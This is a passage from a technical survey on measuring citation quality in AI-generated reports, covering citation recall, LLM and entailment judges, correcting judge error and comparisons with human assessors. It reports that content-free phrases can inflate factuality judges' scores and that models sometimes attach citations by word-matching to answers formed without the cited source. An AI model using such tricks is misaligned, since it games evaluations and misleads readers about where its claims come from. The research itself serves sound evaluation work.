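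Scoring claims seems to rank systems more accurately than scoring whole sentences. On reports submitted to RAGTIME, Martin and colleagues compared automatic rankings with those from human judges, using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. CiteP reached 0.79, against 0.66 for an automatic version of the strict sentence rule. This is fairly strong evidence for scoring claims, because the human judges had marked whole sentences, which should have favoured the sentence rule.

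The results were much weaker for articles written from videos, where models still have trouble checking claims. People's ratings of these articles' overall quality were also a poor guide to how well the videos supported them. The ratings had an average tau of only 0.12 with the ranking produced when human annotators checked the claims against the videos.

### Sentences that need no citation

ALCE gives a transition sentence without a citation a score of 0. Qian and colleagues exempted uncited, unsupported sentences to avoid this penalty. Gao and colleagues had anticipated the objection and argued that almost every sentence their models wrote contained information that needed a citation.

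For short answers, the evidence mostly supports Gao and colleagues' reply. Qian and colleagues' exemption barely changed recall for most models. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators traced each sentence of 1,200 answers to its source and found that 87.0% came from the retrieved documents. Another 9.3% were reasoning from earlier sentences or similar remarks, 3.1% came from the model's own knowledge, and 0.6% repeated the question. The penalty is probably larger for long reports because they have more introductions and transitions.

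Hirsch et al. and Zhu et al. instead have a model judge whether an uncited sentence needs a citation. Zhu et al. instruct the model to require one for a number, a comparison or an empirical result, but not for a transition or a summary of claims already cited. Under these instructions, S6 and S10 both need citations, so the bridge article's score stays at 5/10.

Zhu and colleagues give exempt sentences full marks, which can raise an article's average, whereas leaving them out would be neutral. Under their scoring, adding ten transitions to the bridge article would raise its average from 0.57 to 0.78 without improving any citation. Xu and colleagues criticize the evaluation method of LongCite, a family of models trained to cite, for the same reason. The LongCite models outperformed proprietary models under that method, but in Xu and colleagues' own evaluation, which leaves exempt sentences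 out, the two LongCite models scored about 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.90.

### Better documents that the article did not cite

ALCE scores a sentence using only the documents it cites. Xu and colleagues argue that the quality of a citation also depends on what else the system retrieved. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, so ALCE gives the sentence full recall, even if the system also retrieved a physics book. ALCE can also be too strict. A document that partly supports a sentence scores 0 even when the system retrieved nothing better, although a reader would prefer it to no citation.

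CiteEval therefore gives the evaluator the whole pool, the question and the full answer. The evaluation has three steps:

1. Assign each sentence to its origin: the retrieved documents, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences from the retrieved documents go on to the next step.
2. List the edits that would improve the sentence's citations. The evaluator can delete a citation as misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one to supply missing evidence, refine the support or provide a more credible source.
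3. Rate the citations from 1 to 5 in light of those edits.

For S3, the evaluator would delete D3 as misleading and add D4. For S4, they would add D1. ALCE scores both sentences 0, the same as the false sentence S10, although the edits show that only the citations for S3 and S4 need to change.

Some systems make such changes automatically. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that handled a case much like S3. A sentence said that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage said only that word embeddings (numerical representations of words) are trained on potentially sensitive data. The checker searched the other passages, found one about measuring how models leak information, confirmed that it supported the sentence, and moved the citation there. When it found no support for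 another sentence, it marked the citation as unverified and left the decision to a person.

Three annotators reviewed each answer in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. They kept the existing citation in 67.8% of their actions, added missing evidence in 11.3%, deleted a misleading citation in 6.9%, and added a more credible source in 6.7%.

Xu and colleagues also automated the procedure with GPT-4o. In one version the model lists the edits and then gives a rating. In the other, a formula turns the edits into a rating:

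*r* = Σₖ *d*ₖ(*n*ₖ/*n*) + *b*,

where *n*ₖ is the number of edits of type *k*, *n* is the total number of edits, and the weights *d*ₖ and the constant *b* come from a regression on human ratings of 200 answers. Missing citations lower the rating more than superfluous ones. The final score combines both versions. On 1,000 other answers, it agreed with human ratings better than the older measures did:

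| Measure | Judge | Correlation for sentences | Correlation for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall | T5-XXL | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| LongCite recall | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The gap between the first and last rows overstates what the edits contribute. LongCite's recall, which uses GPT-4o and allows partial support but doesn't use edits, closes more than half of that gap. The human ratings also followed CiteEval's guidelines, which gives a measure built on them an advantage. Still, CiteEval clearly outperforms LongCite's recall with the same judge, so seeing the full pool and reasoning about edits probably helps.

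CiteEval shares a weakness with Qian and colleagues' exemption. It doesn't rate sentences that come only from the model's own knowledge, because no retrieved document could support them. It would leave S6 and S10 unrated, so the invented second deck wouldn't lower the article's score. The benchmark had few such sentences, but CiteEval would exclude more of the text from a system that invents more.

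Xu and colleagues also report a second score that ignores every uncited sentence, because users of commercial search products can see only the cited sources. The choice of score changes which model comes first. Llama-3-70b leads GPT-4o by 0.909 to 0.898 when uncited sentences are included, but GPT-4o leads by 0.949 to 0.926 when they are ignored.

### Supporting sources and sources the model used

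Even a perfect score on all these measures wouldn't show that the model took its claims from the documents it cites. ALCE tests whether a document supports a statement, but not whether the document affected what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues require both for a citation to be faithful.

Causal influence is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass:

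- If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else.
- If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay where it is, provided the answer stays the same.

To apply the first test to S1, an evaluator could change 1931 to 1941 in D1 and run the system again. If the article still gave 1931 and cited D1, the date must have come from somewhere else.

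Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from retrieved documents. It answered questions using five Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They took a short phrase for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words to find a citation for an answer it already had. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

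The 57% is therefore the share of citations that moved under a deliberate test, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes the roughly one-third of runs in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan argue against excluding these runs. When they repeated the experiment with a smaller model, the chosen words appeared in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, so their reappearance doesn't show that the planting had any effect.

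Their control runs also show that this kind of test can easily mislead. When they planted words in a document that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that document at least once in 79–90% of cases. This is not evidence of word matching, because they had selected documents that the answer cited, so the figure without the planted words was 100%. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the planted words had an effect in 11–20% of cases, which is a real effect but much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

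Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, citations followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases for the base model and in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% for the agents. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a small improvement is possible. All the models also received the same five passages, so the result may not hold when the agents do their own searching. A reward for supported citations, like Zhu and colleagues', wouldn't directly solve the problem either, because the reward is the same whether the model used the document or found it afterwards.

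High citation recall may be indirect evidence that a model used its documents. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as correct as those written from documents (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Many sentences were right but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the matching to find support. This suggests that high recall is hard to reach by adding citations afterwards, at least with the simple matching they used in 2023. A model given the documents could do better, because it can word a remembered answer to fit them.

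## How support is judged and how often the judges are wrong

The bridge article's citation recall of 50% is accurate only if the support judge is right about all ten sentences. A long report can contain hundreds of cited sentences, so evaluators usually use a model as the judge, and its mistakes affect the score.

### Entailment models and language models

ALCE judges support with TRUE, a natural language inference model, or entailment model, that Or Honovich and colleagues presented in 2022. Many entailment models take a source text and a claim and return a score between 0 and 1. The evaluator counts the claim as supported if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5.

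A language-model judge also receives written instructions, or a rubric. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time. The instructions suggested asking whether the sentence would be accurate if it began with "according to the citation", which is the AIS test. GPT-4o had to answer "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support", with no explanation. Some evaluators have the judge do more. In ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions, the judge receives a whole section of a report with excerpts from its sources, picks out the claims itself, and gives a verdict on each claim and each citation.

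Long documents are a problem for entailment models, because many of them can read only a few hundred words at once. The evaluator then cuts the document *d* into pieces *d*⁽¹⁾, …, *d*⁽ᴷ⁾, runs the judge *A* on each piece with the claim *c*, and keeps the best result:

*A*(*d*, *c*) = maxₖ *A*(*d*⁽ᵏ⁾, *c*).

Splitting a source into pieces works only if a single piece contains all the evidence. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran the same 7-billion-parameter judge on whole documents and on pieces of about 500 words. For Wikipedia claims with longer source documents, the share of supported claims that the judge accepted fell from 84.4% with whole documents to 63.3% with pieces. Reading only the start of each source instead makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*.

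Evidence spread across several sources causes the same problem. ALCE joins D2 and D3 to judge S5, the sentence about 23 years of tolls. If the joined text is so long that it has to be split, the first and last toll years may land in different pieces. Then no piece supports S5, and it fails. Language models can read much longer texts, but the evaluator still has to supply all the sources together. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o several passages at once and had the impression that it did better with one. Their procedure uses only one passage, so S5 can earn at most partial support.

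An entailment model with a yes-or-no output cannot record partial support. A rubric can include a middle label, but judges then disagree about when to use it, as the TREC results below show.

Judges also rely too much on shared wording. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their adjacent word pairs that also appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected many supported claims that had little overlap. A judge is therefore likely to accept a sentence copied from its source with one wrong number, and may reject a good paraphrase.

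### What a judge's errors do to a score

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If 90% of a system's claims are supported, the judge accepts 0.9 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 84% of them. If 70% are supported, it accepts 0.9 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. The judge's errors lower the better system's score by 6 points, raise the weaker one's by 2, and shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 12.

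In general, let *π* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The measured share is

*p* = *aπ* + *b*(1 − *π*),

and solving for *π* gives the correction

*π* = (*p* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

For the two systems above, this gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 90% and (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 70%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The estimator assumes the judge does better than guessing, so *a* is larger than *b*.

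To use the correction, an evaluator has people label a sample of claims, measures how often the judge accepts supported claims and how often it accepts unsupported ones, and puts the two rates into the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the procedure to a different task, deciding whether two review comments make a similar point. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and resampled both the rates and the papers 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty.

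The correction can be unreliable if the labelled sample contains few unsupported claims. If the sample has ten and the judge accepts three, *b* is 30%, and a measured score of 72% becomes 70%. If the judge had accepted four, the same score would become 64%. The problem is worse when the judge barely separates supported from unsupported claims, because the denominator *a* − *b* is then close to zero and small errors in either rate change the result a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this case.

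Godbole and Jia tested the correction on claims by six language models in four kinds of text. They estimated the judge's error rates from one model's claims, then corrected the scores of the other five. On answers to search queries, the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points. On the other three kinds of text it rose, for example from 3.9 to 15.3 points on one set of news summaries. The correction did worst when the error rates were estimated from the best model's claims. Fewer than 1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims in those summaries were unsupported, so the estimate of *b* was based on only a few claims, and the average error rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

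Moving the judge's threshold worked better. Godbole and Jia chose the threshold at which the judge's total matched the human total on the labelled claims. This reduced the average error on all four kinds of text, to between 1.9 and 6.0 points. Choosing the threshold that gave the most accurate individual verdicts usually made the totals worse.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

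*π* = *h* + *λ*(*p* − *p*₀),

where *h* is the share of supported claims in the labelled sample, *p*₀ is the share of that sample that the judge accepts, and *λ* is a weight chosen to reduce random error. Suppose people find 70% of the sample supported, and the judge accepts 74% of the sample and 72% of all the claims. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 68%. Nothing here gets divided by a small number, but the sample has to come from the system under evaluation.

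All these corrections assume that the judge behaves the same way on the labelled claims as on the rest. The results in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* show how far that can be from true. The researchers first tested five judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
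|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| The checker built into OpenScholar, a literature review system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

They then ran the judges on cited answers that AI agents had written about the scientific literature. The most lenient judge flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest, DeBERTa, flagged about 18%. DeBERTa had accepted only 25% of supported claims in the test set, and at that rate it would have flagged at least 75% of the agents' citations. It must therefore have accepted a far larger share of the agents' supported claims. Putting its test rates into the correction formula would give an impossible support rate of around 360%. The researchers attribute much of the 18% to false rejections,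 which is plausible, but the test rates can't be used to estimate how much.

A judge's errors can also differ from one system to another, which makes even the ranking of the systems unreliable. Godbole and Jia found this in answers to questions written by experts. Human annotators labelled 16.7% of Bing Chat's claims as unsupported, compared with 20.3% for a system built on GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the figures were 34.1% for Bing Chat and 9.8% for the GPT-4 system.

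### Judges with similar accuracy flag different claims

Developers often choose a judge by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia compared five judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets that they divided into 14. The two best were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, at 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, at 76.2%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is a much smaller model built for checking claims.

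The two judges often flagged different claims as unsupported. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one judge were flagged by both, and on 9 datasets, fewer than 65% were. A developer who reads the flagged claims to find out what a system gets wrong could reach a different conclusion with each judge.

Judges with equal accuracy can also tend toward opposite errors. On the expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted about 53% of supported claims and rejected about 68% of unsupported ones.

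These tendencies greatly change the totals. In one system's summaries of media interviews, people judged 19.2% of the claims unsupported, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.4% for a small MiniCheck model. Yet the two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy on this dataset, at 68.5% and 68.8%. The gap widens when a single unsupported claim makes a whole summary fail. Under that rule, 49.0% of the summaries failed when judged by people, 19.2% when judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and 78.8% when judged by the MiniCheck model.

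The 2026 results on scientific agents look similar. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa each judged 300 cited sentences. Agreement between pairs of judges was 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were supported, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which were unsupported, where 1 is perfect. Differences in strictness alone could explain much of the low agreement on unsupported citations. If one judge flags 3% of citations and another flags 18%, their agreement on flags can't exceed about 0.29, even if the stricter judge flags everything the other does. On the labelled test set, the three judges were about equally good at giving supported claims higher scores than unsupported ones, so they may differ mainly in how high a score they require to count a claim as supported.

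The researchers therefore propose to choose the line using human labels, with a method called conformal calibration:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and sort the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the share of unsupported citations to catch, 1 − *α*, and use the *k*th lowest score as the cutoff, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉.
3. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cutoff.

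With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 24. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, the rule has at least a 90% chance of catching each one. In tests with samples of this size, it caught 92%, while a cutoff without the "+ 1" adjustment caught 85%.

The guarantee depends heavily on how closely the calibration examples resemble the claims being judged. The researchers calibrated the cutoff on passages paired with the wrong part of the same paper, which are easy to recognize as mismatches. When the cited passage was about the same topic as the claim but people had judged the claim unsupported, a cutoff meant to catch 90% of such claims caught 37%. Real citation errors are more likely to involve a passage on the same topic, like the toll page that S3 cites for its traffic figure.

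### Empty phrases and outside knowledge

If a score depends on wording, rewording the text can raise it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs typical of the highest-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses", which gives no information about a document's content. They had six judges score the phrase, both alone and added to real summaries.

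SummaC-Conv, an entailment model, and three specialized models, including MiniCheck, scored the fragment alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an empty phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one extreme case, the score of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, past the usual threshold, after the researchers added that the summary followed from the document.

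Splitting an article into claims helps only if the evaluator also removes sentences with no content. Otherwise, the evaluator can count an empty sentence as a separate claim and give it a high score.

The sixth judge, GPT-4o mini with a written prompt, hardly reacted to the phrases, but it tended to rely on facts from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles, some of which had been altered to state something false. A judge should rank a summary that repeats the altered article above one that gives the true fact, because only the first is supported. GPT-4o mini got the order wrong in 3.1% of these cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The rate is low, but the altered articles directly contradicted the true fact. The documents for S6, the true sentence about the footpath, don't mention a footpath at all, so a judge whose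 training covered the bridge might be more likely to mark S6 as supported.

The 2026 language models probably also resist empty phrases, since a small 2024 model already did, but the comparisons with human labels described below don't test this. The problem remains for the smaller judges. A released model such as MiniCheck gives the same scores now as it did in 2024, and researchers still use small specialized judges because they are cheap to run. The 2026 study of scientific agents, for example, used AttrScore.

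### How people and models compare

In the largest comparison with human judges, Thakur and colleagues took answers on 36 topics from 45 submissions to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o and trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both judged how well each sentence's first cited passage supported it. Full support earned 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the average score over sentences with a citation, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences.

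By these rules the bridge article earns one point each for S1, S2, S7 and S8 and half a point each for S5 and S9, for a total of 5 points. Its weighted precision is 5/7 (71%) and its weighted recall is 5/10 (50%).

For 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The two agreed on 56% of 6,742 pairs.

| Label | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
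| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

Much of the disagreement involved the middle label, partial support. In 15.1% of pairs, GPT-4o gave that label where the assessor found no support. Across all pairs, GPT-4o's labels averaged 64% and the assessors' 53%, so the model was about 11 percentage points more lenient.

For the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The change of topics may explain some of the increase, but part of it probably came from assessors accepting a label that looked reasonable. The effect may be stronger when a judge also explains its label. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a model's scores and explanations for research reports and marked 97.5% of them as reasonable. That figure doesn't measure how often the annotators would have given the same score themselves.

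Some of the disagreements at TREC came from the assessors' mistakes rather than GPT-4o's. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. On topics where the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and had sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they knew it to be true. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. But a single extra judge is weak evidence that GPT-4o was better overall, and this person was more lenient than both GPT-4o and the assessors, rating half of the disputed pairs as fully supported.

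GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence fully supported, and it sometimes rated a sentence partially supported only because the cited passage shared its theme. Both mistakes could happen in the bridge article. S9 ends with the cost of the repairs, which is unsupported, and S3 cites a page about the same bridge that has no traffic count. If GPT-4o rated S9 fully supported and S3 partially supported, weighted precision would rise from 71% to 86%.

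Some recent studies find much closer agreement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with two human annotators, who each labelled about a hundred claims. The models agreed with the first annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of the claims, and with the second more often. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so the best model agreed with a person about as often as another person did. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the first annotator and rejected 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, mostly borderline overstatements.

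Better models explain only part of the higher agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used the older GPT-4o mini for five kinds of verdict about citations, and the model still agreed closely with people (Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88). Its verdicts were compared with the majority vote of three annotators, which removes many of the individual mistakes that affected the TREC labels. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for citations in Chinese legal reports, where an expert and the judge applied the same detailed definitions.

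A model's leniency can also vary between studies. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors at TREC, but on the 208 scientific claims it rejected more than half of those that people considered supported. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a judge's error rates from another study, even one that used the same model.

### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

The TREC sentences came from fairly short answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested whether an automatic benchmark agrees with experts about long research reports. They work at the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed the benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. It has 200 real questions about computer science, half of them for development. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores, and their average is the overall score:

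- **Answer recall** is the share of the required points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance** is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision** gives credit to a citation even if it only partly supports its claim.
- **Citation recall** requires full support, as in ALCE.

If a system supplies only the title of a source and no excerpt, the judge can award half credit.

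Five experts, four of them with doctorates, read three reports at a time and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed. The reports came from six systems, including OpenAI's deep research, Perplexity and Elicit. Each set of three gave three pairwise comparisons, 600 in total, and two experts judged every set. They agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons. Each comparison has three possible outcomes, so random choices would agree about a third of the time. The measure is strict because it counts a disagreement even when one expert calls a tie and the other only narrowly prefers one report.

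| Score from the benchmark | Matches an expert's preference | Matches when both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Answer recall | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Answer relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |

The overall score did nearly as well as a second expert. The citation scores matched experts' preferences only about 42% of the time, but this isn't a measure of how often the judge was wrong about citations, because an expert can prefer a report with weaker citations if it is clearer or covers more. The experts also varied widely in how much weight they gave to citations.

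Hwang and colleagues therefore asked the experts about citations directly. For each report, an expert picked five to eight central claims and checked their sources. The benchmark's citation recall matched the experts' choice of winner in 63.3% of comparisons on 20 questions close to their own fields, and in 53.3% on 25 questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. The researchers suggest that people with deeper knowledge expect more from a source. But with only 60 comparisons in the first set and 75 in the second, the ten-point difference could be due to chance. Citation precision matched the experts' choice in about 50% of comparisons on both sets.

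This comparison was still imperfect because the experts and the judge model often checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing judged 80 claims that the model had also judged, using the same excerpts. They agreed with the model about whether the citations fully supported the claim for 69% of claims, and about whether an individual citation supported its claim for 75% of citations.

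In 85% of the disagreements, the model found full support and the researcher didn't. If 31% of all verdicts differed, the model's citation recall on these claims was about 22 points higher than the researchers'. Some of the claims were hard to understand, especially those from Elicit. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

Hwang and colleagues rescored the same reports with several judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whichever model they used, citation recall matched the experts' preferences in only 40% to 44% of comparisons. They didn't repeat the 80-claim test with the other models, so the newer judges may be less lenient about whether a source supports a claim.

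### Single reports and rankings of systems

In both human studies, judges were more reliable about systems than about individual texts. At TREC, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on just over half of the labels, but their rankings of the submissions had a Kendall's tau above 0.79. The overall ScholarQA-CS2 score had a tau of 0.40 with the experts' preferences when ranking the six systems, and 0.25 for individual reports.

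The bridge article shows why a single score is so uncertain. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, checks each of the article's ten sentences, and its errors are independent. Five sentences are fully supported by their citations, so true recall is 50%. On average the judge accepts 4.5 of those five and 1.5 of the others, for a measured recall of 60%. In a single run on a similar article, measured recall falls between 50% and 70% about four times in five, and all ten verdicts are right only one time in ten. The correction formula turns 50% into 33% and 70% into 67%, so the score of one short article is still uncertain after correction.

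Over 100 articles of this kind, the average would almost always fall within about 2.5 points of 60%. Averaging reduces the random error but leaves the ten points of leniency. That leniency doesn't affect a ranking if the judge is equally lenient towards every system, but it can distort the ranking if the judge isn't, as happened with Elicit. The benchmark ranked Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. Excluding Elicit raised the tau for systems from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their reformatting made Elicit's reports harder to read. If so, the experts ranked Elicit low partly because of how the study presented its reports.

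Agreement with experts also depends on how far apart the systems are. When Hwang and colleagues compared only the best and worst systems, the benchmark's overall score matched the experts' preferences in 83.7% of comparisons. With only the two best systems, it matched them in 43.4%, and the experts agreed with each other in just 55.3%. Small leads at the top of a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one system is better, particularly since an imperfect judge shrinks the differences. With the judge from the earlier example, a real lead of five points would appear as three.

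## Whether anything in the retrieved documents supports the text

In the bridge article, the traffic figure (S3) and the designer's name (S4) fail citation recall, although the system had fetched pages that support both. An evaluator can measure how much of an article has no basis in the sources by ignoring the citations and checking each claim against all the retrieved pages. The pool support rate is the share of claims that those pages support.

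### Checking each claim against every document

The result depends on whether documents may be combined. For a pool *D*, claims *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ and a judge φ that outputs 1 or 0, the two versions are

combined rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ φ(concat(*D*), *c*ᵢ)

single-document rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max_{*d* ∈ *D*} φ(*d*, *c*ᵢ).

In the bridge article, D1 alone supports S1, S2, S4, S7 and S8, and D4 alone supports S3, so the single-document rate is 6/10. S5, the sentence about 23 years of tolls, needs D2 and D3 together, so the rate rises to 7/10 when documents can be combined. S9 fails on both measures because no page gives the cost of the repairs. Citation recall was 5/10. The combined rate is higher because it also counts S3 and S4, whose only problem is their citations.

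Combining documents suits research reports, but it also gives the judge more ways to make mistakes. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested models that verify the memories AI agents build from their past records. Searching the whole history turned up support that the writer's citations had missed. However, the verifiers accepted more unsupported combinations when plausible premises were spread over several records than when the history was irrelevant. Similarly, a judge that reads one page about the end of a toll and another about heavier traffic might accept that traffic grew because the toll ended, even though neither page contains that causal claim.

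With a large pool, checking one document at a time is often the only practical choice. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI search products, has a model decide for every statement and every listed source whether the source supports the statement. The verdicts form a matrix *F* of ones and zeros, and a second matrix *C* of the same shape records which statement cites which source. With ⊙ for multiplication cell by cell, two citation scores follow:

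citation accuracy = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*C*

citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*F*.

Accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source, and thoroughness is the share of supporting sources that the article cites where they apply. A statement is unsupported if its row in *F* has no ones. For the bridge article, *F* has six ones, *C* has nine, and four cells contain a one in both. Accuracy is therefore 4/9 (44%), thoroughness is 4/6 (67%), and 4 of 10 statements are unsupported. S5 counts as unsupported even though its two toll pages together prove it.

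*DeepTRACE* searches only the sources that a product lists for the user, which may be fewer than the product fetched. The auditors couldn't retrieve about 15% of the web addresses, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and left those sources out. A statement with only a paywalled source would therefore count as unsupported.

Whichever pool of documents is used, the judge has to check that the documents support the text, not just that they don't contradict it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that penalizes only claims that contradict the documents. Answers written from retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. Under that rule, S10, the invented second deck, would pass unless one of the six pages contradicted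 it.

### Document coverage

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvergeWriter*, present a system that writes long articles from Wikipedia and a pool measure that works on paragraphs. They call it document coverage, although it is a share of the article's paragraphs and says nothing about how many documents the article uses. They calculate it as follows:

1. Split the article into paragraphs. Remove headings and fragments that contain only citations or formatting, and merge or discard fragments too short to stand alone.
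2. For each paragraph, fetch the two most similar documents from the collection.
3. Ask a language model whether these documents support the paragraph.
4. Count the paragraph as supported if at least one document does.
5. Divide the number of supported paragraphs by the total.

| Paragraph of the bridge article | What single documents support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening date and span | D1 supports both sentences | supported |
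| 2. Traffic and designer | D4 supports S3, D1 supports S4, none supports both | unsupported |
| 3. Tolls and footpath | no document supports either sentence alone | unsupported |
| 4. Opening date and span again | D1 supports both sentences | supported |
| 5. Repairs and second deck | D4 supports half of S9, none supports S10 | unsupported |

Strict document coverage is therefore 2/5, or 40%. Paragraph 2 fails even though each of its sentences has a supporting document in the pool. If the search returned both D1 and D4 and the judge could combine them, coverage would rise to 3/5.

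These results assume the judge requires support for everything in the paragraph. Ji and colleagues tell it to judge strictly, but they explain support as content that is "relevant and conflict-free". Read leniently, this could let paragraph 5 pass, because D4 is about the repairs and doesn't contradict the rest. If no page in the pool contradicts the article, all five paragraphs could pass on this reading. The judge evidently didn't apply such a lenient standard, since one of the methods below scored only 2%.

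A judge may also reject a long paragraph just because it contains more to check. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports a related effect. The researchers left the memories unchanged but asked the verifier to check four more requirements, all known to be true. With a Llama model as the verifier, the share of memories accepted fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. With a Qwen model, it fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. If the effect carries over to paragraphs, its size depends heavily on the judge.

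### Five writing methods compared

Ji and colleagues compared five methods on 60 topics from WildSeek, a collection based on what real users had explored with AI research tools. All five used Wikipedia as their only source:

- Direct RAG searches once and writes the whole article in one step.
- Two-Stage RAG writes an outline from retrieved documents, then searches again for each section.
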